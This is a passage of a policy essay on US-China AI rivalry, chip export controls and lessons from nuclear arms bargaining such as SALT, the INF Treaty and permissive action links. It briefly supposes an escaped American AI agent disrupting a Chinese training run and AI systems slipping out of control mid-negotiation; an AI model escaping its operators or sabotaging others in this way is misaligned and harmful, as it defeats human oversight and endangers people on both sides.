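Amodei's language may also make the West less willing to cooperate with China. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser's letter to The Straits Times, makes this argument. It cites research that people resist cooperating with an adversary against a common threat when they hear that adversary described negatively. The letter acknowledges that the research dealt with the public and not with leaders. But an American president who wanted a deal with Beijing would need public support, and a campaign for chip controls that presents China as a grave danger could make that support harder to find.

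### How pressure can backfire

A common objection to chip controls is that they push China to make its own chips. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its chip industry years before the controls began, and that this has not closed the gap. It cites a forecast that Huawei would produce 4% as much processing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. China's chipmakers also lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

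That answer is good up to 2028 but weaker after that. When Washington tightened its controls in November, shares in the Chinese AI developers MiniMax and Z.AI fell by more than 6%, while those of China's largest chipmaker, Semiconductor Manufacturing International, rose by as much as 9%. Investors evidently expected the controls to hurt Chinese AI companies and help Chinese chipmakers. They may be wrong about the chipmakers, but if they are right, the controls will become weaker leverage over time, and Washington should try to trade them for concessions soon.

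Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before a US Senate committee, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones, as Xiao Qian pointed out in September. It is therefore not a neutral adviser, though that does not make its argument false.

A second difficulty is that a small lead encourages haste. Sacks concluded from his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead that "every month counts", and a government that believes this will be reluctant to delay for safety tests. Anthropic agrees that a close race makes companies and governments less careful, and concludes that the lead should be larger. The Institute for Law & AI concludes instead that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because cooperation could let both countries reach transformative AI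 at around the same time.

The invented numbers partly support each of them. Evenly matched governments both prefer mutual restraint to a race even if they see no danger, while a leader that expects to win four times out of five does so only if it is somewhat worried about the danger. But evenly matched rivals also have the most reason to cut corners if talks fail, so a large lead makes failed talks less dangerous.

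The leading country must also be willing to use its lead. The United States was ahead throughout 2026, but Trump and Bessent treated its lead as something to protect, and neither offered to give up any of it for a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the same conflict in Amodei's position, since he fears both moving too fast and letting China close the gap.

A columnist in The New Indian Express makes a more technical criticism, which concerns subversion, the case in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* where the leader pauses and the follower races. The columnist argues that subversion ends when the follower becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. By the columnist's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Amodei could answer that a follower with fewer chips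 has less chance of overtaking and so less reason to race. Even so, Washington would give up very little by sharing more incident data, and Amodei writes surprisingly little about it.

Finally, the country that is behind cannot easily tell a proposed pause from an attempt to keep it behind, and Beijing has some grounds for suspicion. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the US chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can steer AI by controlling the processors it needs. A Chinese official who hears a new American safety proposal may reasonably wonder what restriction will follow.

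In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that democracies form a coalition whose members share chips with one another, deny them to outsiders, and gradually admit other countries that accept the coalition's standards. A country behind in AI could then get chips by joining, but the standards include rejecting AI-powered repression as well as managing AI's risks. There are good reasons to want China to reject such repression, yet as an offer in safety talks, this would ask the Communist Party to change how it governs in return for chips, and the party would almost certainly refuse.

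In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful. A longer lead gives American laboratories more time to work out how to control such AI, but only if they slow down and use the time for that.

### Offering to relax the controls

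A narrower bargain would exchange chips for safety alone. The United States would relax particular chip controls as China accepted limits on its most advanced models and let others check that it was complying. This is a stricter version of the "chips for safety" deal that the Carnegie Endowment described.

By the rough rule above, allowing China to double its compute would shorten the US lead by just over three months. The agreed limits would make that loss matter less, because Chinese companies could use the chips to run existing models for more customers but not to train anything above the limit. Serving more customers would also suit Xi's priority of spreading AI through the economy. Each government would then get something it values more than what it gives up, which is the best argument for the deal.

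The main weakness is that Washington cannot take back chips it has sold if China breaks its promise. Rented access is safer, because the owner of an overseas data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules. An American negotiator might therefore offer rentals first and sales much later.

Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests that the two governments negotiate a cap on how many gigawatts of new data centres each may build. The effect on the American lead would depend on how the cap is set. If the United States has 16 units of capacity and China has one, letting each add two would cut the American advantage from 16:1 to 6:1, while letting each expand by the same percentage would preserve it. Beijing would want the fixed allowance and Washington the percentage, even if both were equally frightened of AI.

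On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump was to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips abroad. Companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would need US licences to buy the most advanced chips, according to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). The rule also requires licences to rent large quantities of these chips to Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental*. Data centres that already served Chinese AI companies had 90 days to obtain licences.

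China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but asked in the same statement to settle the dispute through consultation. Both ministries said the rule broke understandings between the two countries. The Business Times describes one of these as a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals.

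Xi and Trump met anyway and promised more cooperation on AI. As in September, pressure over chips did not stop the talks. But the rule was poorly designed as leverage for safety, because Washington had not offered to lift it if Beijing tested its models more carefully. Schelling's hitchhiker, by contrast, knew that he could make the driver slow down by throwing away the gun. The rule was probably never meant as leverage for safety. The Commerce Department said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing restrictions, and it was under pressure at home over reports of smuggling.

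### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons, a far greater lead than it now has in AI. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect every country. No government would be able to veto its own punishment. Once this system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

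Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls. Baruch's plan would have required Moscow to open its territory and give up its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs, but under Gromyko's, Washington would have had to disarm before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing.

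Neither government wanted to make the first concession. On 1 July, during the talks, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. Truman told Baruch that month that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. At the end of December the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement and soon failed.

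A better offer might have failed too. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judges that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb even if his Western allies had told him about theirs during the war. The plan's failure is therefore only weak evidence that Washington missed an opportunity, and better evidence that even a leader with a monopoly cannot make a determined follower accept terms under which the leader disarms last.

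The Americans also overestimated how long their lead would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949. A government that expects a long lead has little reason to improve its offer, and may realize too late that it should have done so.

The risk of losing control of AI might make agreement easier than it was over nuclear weapons. Truman did not have to fear that American bombs would escape his control, so he had no such reason to give them up. An American president who feared losing control of AI would have a reason to stop, and could offer to halt at the same time as Beijing. That would avoid the quarrel over who goes first, but it would still leave China behind.

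### Threatening to sabotage the winner

A follower that fears being left behind permanently can also attack the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a theory of deterrence on this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that tries to build superintelligence alone endangers its rivals, because it will either dominate them or lose control of the system. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project if they can. If every state expects this sabotage, none should try to build superintelligence alone.

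Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. A rival could begin by spying and secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally bomb them. They think MAIM already describes relations between the major powers because AI projects are so easy to sabotage. To make it more stable, they want governments to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build large data centres far from cities.

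Under Schelling's formula, this threat is better than one that lets the shared danger grow, because the danger of an attack largely ends when the rival stops its project, leaving little risk after compliance. The weaker side can also make this threat, since China could damage an American data centre without matching American models. This complicates Anthropic's argument, because a two-year American lead might give Beijing a reason to negotiate but might also convince it to attack.

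The comparison with nuclear deterrence is partly misleading, because MAIM requires a state to strike first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. Under mutual assured destruction, a state promises to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which everyone can see. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, doubted in 2025 that states could reliably disable a rival's AI project, and warned that attempts could escalate. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless one for it.

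Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to a decisive breakthrough. Spies would raise the alarm 80% of the time if the rival were close and 10% of the time if it were not. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is close would be about 30%, so about seven in ten strikes launched in response to alarms would hit a rival that was not close to a breakthrough. These numbers are made up, but better ones would be hard to get. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, just like one that answers questions about recipes.

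Defenders of MAIM can answer that deterrence does not need certainty. A government might abandon a reckless project if it saw even a moderate chance of losing a data centre that cost tens of billions of dollars. It might also let inspectors in to show that a project was harmless.

Past attacks on nuclear programmes suggest a different response. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had no firm weapons programme at the time, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. A government whose AI project survived an attack might likewise hide it, work faster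 and distrust outside inspectors.

The threat would also add to Xiao's worry about accidents that look deliberate. If an escaped American AI agent disrupted a training run in a Chinese laboratory when Beijing already expected sabotage, Beijing could easily mistake the accident for the first step of an attack.

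## Building something in order to trade it away

A government can also put pressure on a rival by building something the rival fears and then offering to give it up. Such bargaining chips are older than nuclear weapons. At the Washington Naval Conference, which ended in February 1922, the United States agreed to abandon a huge wartime shipbuilding programme, and Britain and Japan accepted limits on their fleets. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, doubts that anyone gave up much. Congress was unlikely to pay for the American ships, many of the British ones were obsolete, and Japan's limit was well above the size of its existing fleet.

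Hayes was writing during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union bargained over long-range nuclear weapons from 1969 to 1979. American officials defended one weapon after another as a bargaining chip, and scholars began to study the tactic itself, as in *The bargaining chip and SALT* (Bresler and Gray, 1977).

### When a chip can work

A bargaining chip works only if the rival fears the programme and expects it to go ahead if there is no deal. The owner must also want the concession more than the programme, and the two sides must make the exchange before the programme gains enough domestic supporters to prevent it from being traded away.

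Hayes explains why these conditions conflict. No competent negotiator makes concessions to stop a weapon that its owner was going to cancel anyway, so the owner has to fund it, test it and insist in public that the country needs it. But the money spent and the careers built on the programme make it harder to cancel, and some of the people who hear the public case come to believe it. Even an obsolete weapon can become "indispensable" once officials have spent years looking for reasons to keep it.

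The opportunity to trade a programme away may be short. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington starts a programme that would do Moscow 50 units of harm if finished. In exchange for dropping it, Washington wants a concession that would do Moscow 20 units of harm and be worth 30 units to Washington. Moscow should concede only if it sees more than a 40% chance that Washington will finish the programme without a deal, since 40% of 50 is 20. Washington should trade only while it values the programme at less than 30. Each year the programme becomes more likely to survive, which makes Moscow more willing to concede, but Washington also becomes more attached to it and less willing to trade.

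| Year | Chance of completion without a deal | Value of the programme to Washington | Would Moscow concede? | Would Washington trade? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 30% | 13 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 45% | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 60% | 29 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 75% | 37 | Yes | No |

The United States and China can make a deal only in years three and four. If the talks start late or take too long, Washington will be left with a weapon it started building only to trade away.

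Moscow can also answer with bargaining chips of its own. Hayes argues that if both governments insist on ending up equal, each will use its chips to cancel the other's, and neither will have a reason to reduce the forces it values. If the talks fail, both will have new weapons. He thinks Washington would do better to announce a modest cut and publicly challenge Moscow to match it.

### Missile defence and the 1972 treaty

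In March 1969 President Richard Nixon announced Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would shoot down incoming missiles. It would protect American missile sites first and cities later. It would also give American negotiators something to trade, which may have been its main purpose. In August an amendment to stop the programme failed in the Senate on a 50 to 50 vote. A participant in the arms talks recalled in *The bargaining chip theory* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1982) that officials repeatedly told Congress that a vote against ABM would undercut the American negotiator.

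The American and Soviet governments both feared missile defence because a country that could shoot down most of the missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might dare to launch one. By 1970 Moscow wanted a treaty limiting only missile defences. Washington insisted on limiting offensive missiles too, and Moscow eventually agreed.

Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed both parts of the bargain, known as SALT I, on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a protocol in 1974 reduced this to one site. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of missile launchers. According to the US Department of Defense's official history *SALT II*, it left the Soviet Union with 1,618 intercontinental missiles and the United States with 1,054. But the Soviet Union had been adding missiles and the United States had not.

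Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, credits the American programme with an important part in producing the treaty, though he admits that causation is hard to establish. The writer in The Christian Science Monitor drew a different lesson, pointing out that ABM was the only bargaining chip Washington had ever traded and the one that Congress and the public had most strongly opposed. Many experts doubted that it would work, so Washington may have given up something it would never have finished. But Congress might have cancelled Safeguard before the treaty if officials had not been able to call it a bargaining chip.

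Other historians look at motives beyond the weapons themselves. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that by the late 1960s both superpowers worried about restless allies, the cost of the Cold War and the spread of nuclear weapons, so each had reasons to settle that did not depend on Safeguard. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) emphasises that the treaty appealed to Americans with different goals, whether disarmament, stability or an advantage over Moscow. Safeguard probably helped Washington get a limit on offensive missiles, which Moscow had wanted to leave out. It is much less likely that Safeguard would have produced a treaty if the Soviet Union had not already wanted one.

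The timing was also good. The United States completed only one ABM site, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational in October 1975.

### Multiple warheads

SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun testing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) in 1968, which allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. One reason to build them was to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. The ABM Treaty largely removed that reason, but by then the United States had been deploying MIRVs for two years.

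Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, had argued for a ban in 1969. He warned that if the two governments left some weapons unlimited, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (Kieninger, 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). In April 1970 each government proposed a ban that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American version required inspectors on Soviet territory. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but allowed tests, which the Soviet Union still needed and the United States had already carried out.

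Hayes thinks the American tests ended the chance for an agreement not to deploy missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs). Satellites could detect a MIRV test, but they could not show how many warheads a missile in its silo carried. Once the United States had tested MIRVs, Moscow could not check a promise not to deploy them.

Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, defended the decision in a 1983 essay for Time, *A New Approach to Arms Control*. He wrote that MIRVs were the only funded offensive programme that could counter the Soviet build-up, that officials doubted Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to threaten American ones, and that Moscow had ignored hints about a ban. Kieninger is more critical, arguing that Nixon and Kissinger hoped to regain nuclear superiority and misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would catch up. Washington never made a serious offer, so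 historians cannot settle whether Moscow would have accepted one.

In June 1972 Kissinger's deputy put the American total at about 5,900 warheads and the Soviet total at 3,700. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and soon added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. An official quoted in *Reflections The SALT Process* later estimated that each country had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972. Both countries were also less secure, because a missile with several accurate warheads could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, giving an advantage to whichever side fired first.

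By 1973 the United States wanted the Soviet Union to limit its MIRVs, and had to decide what to offer in return. Two of Kissinger's aides told him that American leverage came from programmes already under way, such as the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber, and that the United States would have to limit some of them. The Pentagon had plenty of programmes to trade by then, but according to the US Department of Defense, it refused to limit any.

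### Cruise missiles

A cruise missile is a small pilotless aircraft that carries a warhead. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Cruise Missiles* (2010) that the modern kind began with Nixon's search for leverage in the SALT arms talks. But William Clements, the Pentagon's second most senior official, said in 1977 that he had proposed the missiles to Kissinger because guidance, engines and electronics had improved, and that Kissinger had approved. Both accounts may be true if Kissinger wanted to bargain with the missiles that Clements had proposed as weapons.

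The armed forces soon found uses for the cruise missile. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records Kissinger complaining that James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, wanted a ship-launched version so that he could hit the Soviet port of Murmansk if the Soviet Union invaded northern Norway. One aide replied that Schlesinger could use an existing missile for that, and another did not see why the country needed the new one. The missile had been meant as a bargaining chip, but it had become an obstacle to the agreement with Moscow that the three men were discussing how to reach.

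A protocol to the 1979 SALT II treaty barred the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on land or at sea, but only until the end of 1981, and the Senate never approved the treaty. By the end of 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

Krepon adds that the cruise missiles were most useful with conventional warheads and helped turn the Pentagon's interest away from nuclear weapons. Washington's failure to trade them away therefore had some benefit, but nobody had planned it. The missiles also made later agreements harder to verify, because an inspector cannot tell a missile's range or warhead type from the outside.

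### NATO's missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its older medium-range missiles with the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. On 12 December 1979 NATO announced a two-part response. It would deploy 572 American missiles in Europe from 1983, made up of 108 fast Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles. The United States would also offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons, and NATO would adjust its plans to the results.

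The threat had some effect before any missile arrived. In October 1979, as NATO prepared its decision, Brezhnev offered to reduce Soviet medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed none. In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan went further with the zero option, offering to cancel the whole deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its SS-20s and the older missiles they were replacing.

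The Soviet Union refused, and it had good reason to wait. Millions of Western Europeans were protesting against the American missiles and might have stopped them without a Soviet concession. In 1982 the two negotiators privately outlined a compromise during a walk in the woods near Geneva, but neither government accepted it. The first American missiles arrived in November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks.

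The talks resumed in 1985, around the time Gorbachev came to power. On 8 December 1987 he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, under each other's inspection. The treaty covered ground-launched cruise missiles, so Washington finally got something in return for part of the cruise missile programme it had failed to trade away in SALT.

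The 1987 INF Treaty is the best case for building first and bargaining afterwards. The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, on terms close to those it had rejected in 1981. Gorbachev later compared the Pershing II to a pistol held to his country's head, which suggests he feared it. But in a 1991 article, "Did 'Peace through Strength' End the Cold War?", the political scientist Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that the change in Soviet thinking under Gorbachev mattered more than NATO's firmness.

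The dates partly support him. The Soviets walked out of talks over the deployment in 1983, and they kept adding SS-20s until they had more than 400 launchers in service. But when a Soviet leader who wanted an agreement took power, he could get the American missiles removed in return for scrapping the SS-20s. Without them, he would have had to ask his generals to give up a new weapon for nothing.

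NATO's missiles had gained defenders by 1987. Its supreme commander in Europe, General Bernard Rogers, opposed removing them, and Nixon and Kissinger publicly criticised the proposed deal. The Senate still approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5. Approval was easier because NATO had linked the missiles to negotiations from the day it announced them, so Reagan could present their removal as a success.

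### What Reagan would not trade

In March 1983 Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. The aim of his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was to destroy missiles in flight, using weapons in space and other methods. Many of his advisers doubted that it would work as he described, and some saw it as an excellent bargaining chip.

Gorbachev tried to trade arms cuts for limits on SDI when he met Reagan in Reykjavik, Iceland, on 11 and 12 October 1986. He proposed halving long-range nuclear arsenals and removing medium-range missiles from Europe, and by the second day the two men were discussing the abolition of all nuclear weapons. In return, Gorbachev wanted the United States to keep to the ABM Treaty for ten years and confine its SDI work to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and they left without an agreement.

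The Soviet Union feared SDI, so the programme met that condition, but Reagan did not want to give it up. He believed in the shield and had promised it to the American public. He offered to share it with the Soviet Union once it was ready, but Gorbachev replied that he could not take this seriously from a country that would not even share milking machines. An American president who promised to share the benefits of superintelligence while refusing to sell China advanced chips could expect a similar answer.

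Reagan's admirers say that he was right not to trade SDI away. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his demand that any deal on medium-range missiles also limit SDI, and Reagan got the INF Treaty without limiting it. Two weeks earlier, Sakharov, newly released from internal exile, had argued in Moscow that SDI would never stop a determined attack and that the Soviet Union should stop making other agreements depend on it. Gorbachev may already have been moving that way. But if Sakharov was right about SDI, Moscow's best response was to stop fearing it instead of bargaining over it.

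Reagan's critics reply that he gave up the chance of a much larger deal to protect a system that never came close to working. In 1993 the Clinton administration abandoned the plan for a shield in space. SDI also weakened the ABM Treaty, which the earlier bargaining chip had secured. The National Security Archive describes how government lawyers strained to interpret the treaty as allowing the Pentagon to develop and deploy defences in space.

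### A Manhattan Project as a chip

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The commission wanted the United States to have AGI, not to trade it away. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, repeats a journalist's criticism that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. He warns that the programme might start the very race it was meant to respond to.

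Washington could still try to use such a programme as a bargaining chip. Following NATO's example, it would announce the programme together with the terms for cancelling it. It might say that the programme will begin in a year unless Beijing accepts joint limits on the largest training runs.

Beijing would probably fear a US AGI project built as a bargaining chip, perhaps enough to attack first, as Brakel (2024) warns in *Panda vs. Eagle*. A bargaining chip has to frighten the rival into making concessions without provoking an attack, and nobody knows where that threshold is for AGI. Beijing would more likely copy the project, as Moscow copied US multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs).

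A smaller advantage would be a safer bargaining chip. Mateusz considers a lead that improves Washington's negotiating position without letting it dictate terms, and observes that advocates of racing rarely say how they would use such a lead. The commission's proposal doesn't explain this either. Unless Washington says what it would accept in exchange for trading away the project, Beijing cannot make the trade.

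A more basic problem is that Washington could not fully give up what it had built. If a laboratory deleted a model, its researchers would still remember how they trained it, and someone could hide a copy in a small room. If the data centres remained, the project could restart within months. Destroying Pershing II missiles did not destroy the knowledge of how to make them either, but rebuilding them would have taken factories, years and visible work.

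In the invented example above, suppose Washington could restart the programme so easily that a deal would remove only half the harm the rival feared. The rival should then accept the deal only if it saw more than an 80% chance that Washington would otherwise finish the programme. On the same trend, the chance first passes 80% in year six, but by then Washington values the programme at 45 and will no longer trade it away for 30, so the two sides can never make a deal.

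AI would also be harder to trade away because it makes money. Safeguard and the Pershing II earned nothing and would have kept costing taxpayers money, and missile defence was a good bargaining chip partly because so many Americans were happy to give it up. A powerful AI model earns money, helps its owner build the next model, and has obvious uses in medicine, business and war. A Manhattan Project for AI would therefore have defenders from its first day, and its value to the United States might exceed anything China could offer.

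Most of those defenders would be private owners. The original Manhattan Project belonged to the government, as did NATO's missiles. A president who traded away an AI programme would be giving up the plans of companies and their shareholders, who could sue, lobby Congress or move some of their work abroad. Washington has some power over these companies, and in 2026 it took two of Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. But making a company permanently abandon its best product in return for a Chinese promise would be much harder.

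The government could own the project outright, which would make it easier to give up. Private laboratories would then have to stop too, or Beijing would be making concessions to Washington for closing only one of several competitors.

Finally, an AI programme can do harm before anyone trades it away, because a system might escape control during the negotiations. Suppose each year of work carries a 1% chance of a loss of control that would leave Washington worse off by 1,000. After three years the expected loss is about 30, which equals the full value of the concession.

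That danger also affects what Washington can get in return for stopping. A government that fears its own project will be more willing to give it up, which is one of the conditions for success. But if Beijing knows this, it can wait for Washington to stop without a deal, as Moscow waited for European protesters to stop NATO's missiles. To hold out for concessions, American officials would have to sound less worried than they were. They would then be telling Beijing that the project was safe enough to continue, while asking it to accept limits because such projects are dangerous.

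### Having something to exchange

Defenders of bargaining chips reply, persuasively, that a government with no credible programme has nothing to trade. Cooper observes that Russia and China have expanded their nuclear forces for more than a decade, while the United States has mostly replaced old weapons with similar new ones. He adds that neither Russia nor China has shown much interest in American proposals for arms control, and asks why they would accept limits on an arms race when they are the only ones racing. Gorbachev would certainly have been less interested in Reagan's zero option if NATO had cancelled its missiles in 1982.

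In January 1974 Schlesinger told Kissinger that American bargaining power lay in the country's ability to begin a huge build-up if Moscow would not bargain, not in Trident or the B-1. Kissinger answered that this would work only if the Soviets believed it. By Schlesinger's reasoning, Washington would not need to start a Manhattan Project for AI, because American companies, chips and money already show that it could. Holding a build-up in reserve would also add less to the shared danger than starting one.

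An offer needs something real behind it, as the reply says, but American companies are already building the most advanced AI in the world, so Washington has plenty to offer without a new national project. In 1973, Kissinger's aides likewise told him to look for leverage in existing programmes and to accept that he would have to limit some of them. Washington has been unwilling to accept such limits. A new project would not change that, and would probably create more opponents of any limit.

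Cooper's own advice also counts against the commission's proposal. He recommends that a country that is falling behind carry out a limited build-up to restore a rough balance and offer a treaty alongside it. He says seeking nuclear superiority would all but rule out cooperative arms control. The United States is ahead in AI, and a project to reach AGI first would be an attempt to gain superiority.

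His argument fits China's position better. Beijing could announce a state project to build superintelligence and offer to cancel it if Washington accepted joint limits or relaxed its chip controls. Because China does not yet seem committed to such a project, it would be giving up little. But American officials would have reason to doubt that China had enough processors to finish the project, and those who believed the threat would cite it as proof that China had been racing all along. They would be more likely to ask Congress to fund a similar American project than to support a treaty.

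If either government wants a bargaining chip in AI, past cases suggest choosing something narrow, physical and unfinished. A planned training run, or a very large data centre that has permits but no processors, would fit this description better than a programme to reach AGI. Its owner could postpone either without giving up products it already sells, as OpenAI did when it held back its largest planned run in August 2026. The delay would reduce the danger a little even if the rival gave nothing in return. But an offer to postpone a training run would be worth most before the run began, because afterwards the developer would have the finished model and know how to make another.

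## Holding back safety work until the other side pays

Safety work can serve as a bargaining chip because a rival may want more of it, unlike missiles or planned training runs, which a rival wants stopped. If American engineers learned how to make a model obey every shutdown command, Washington could keep the method from Chinese laboratories until Beijing made a concession. It could also refuse to require American laboratories to run a shutdown test until China required the same of Chinese laboratories. Beijing could use either tactic against Washington. In each case, the government withholding safety work would share the danger with the government it was pressing.

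### Why a country might help its rival

An AI agent that escapes its operators can cross a border in seconds, so a Chinese laboratory's failure could harm Americans as much as an American laboratory's. If Americans know how to prevent such a failure and the Chinese do not, Americans stay exposed to it. Sheehan suggests a rough test for what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it.

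Whether that is a good bargain depends on how likely an accident is and how close the race is. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each government lost 1,000 in a catastrophe and valued winning the race at 150 more than losing it. Suppose a Chinese project has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the technique cuts that risk by a quarter, the reduction of one percentage point is worth 10 to the United States. If the extra capability also raises China's chance of winning by one percentage point, the United States loses 1.5. On these numbers, Washington should give the technique away unless it thinks the original risk is below 0.6%.

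The calculation assumes that Chinese companies would use the safer model as they used the old one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. If each use of a model became 25% less risky, and Chinese companies then used it a third more often, the total risk would be unchanged. China would also keep the extra capability.

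Military use is the hardest case, because commanders also want weapons that obey. RAND expects that if AI were more dependable, armed forces would use it in more systems, which would make China a stronger opponent. It also worries that if AI became a little safer but was still unreliable, officers might trust it enough to use it where a malfunction could start a crisis.

A common reply is that China's researchers are good enough to discover most of these techniques themselves. RAND accepts much of this but thinks a technical lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. During those months, Chinese laboratories would also be working without the safety technique.

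### The locks on nuclear weapons

In 1960, members of Congress who toured NATO bases in Europe were alarmed to find American nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a lone American sentry. Two years later, President John Kennedy ordered permissive action links for the American weapons there. These locks prevent anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code held by senior commanders. They can stop a thief or a rogue officer, but they don't increase the weapon's explosive power.

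The United States then shared basic designs for the locks with its main enemy, the Soviet Union, in the early 1960s, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, also described the idea publicly at a conference in Michigan in December 1962. Washington did not ask for anything in return. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so Soviet locks were useful to the United States even if it got nothing else for sharing the designs.

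Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons why the disclosure was possible. Both governments could see the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early locks were so simple that American experts could explain them without revealing weapons secrets. RAND adds that American and Soviet experts already had a history of contact. It is hard to know how much the disclosure changed Soviet practice, because Moscow had always kept close political control of its warheads.

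Later attempts to help China and Pakistan went less well. According to RAND, circumstances tended to favour sharing in both cases, but the lack of earlier contact hindered it. American and Chinese weapons scientists began regular exchanges only in the mid-1990s, and these ended a few years later amid American accusations of Chinese spying. American officials also feared that better locks would encourage Pakistan's army to keep its weapons closer to launch, which might raise the total risk even if the risk from each weapon fell.

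In November 2007, David Sanger and William Broad reported in The New York Times that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan guard its nuclear arsenal. Washington had not supplied its warhead locks. Pakistani officials had doubts too, suspecting that American technology inside their warheads might contain a secret switch to disable them.

Chinese engineers might suspect the same of American safety software. Bucknall and colleagues list this as a general risk of joint work, since either side could hide a weakness in a tool that both would use. They suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. An American could also explain how a shutdown test works and leave Chinese engineers to write their own version, much as McNaughton explained a lock without handing one over.

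The comparison with AI fails because the methods that make a language model obedient also helped make it worth selling, while a lock leaves the bomb itself unchanged.

### Which techniques would strengthen a rival

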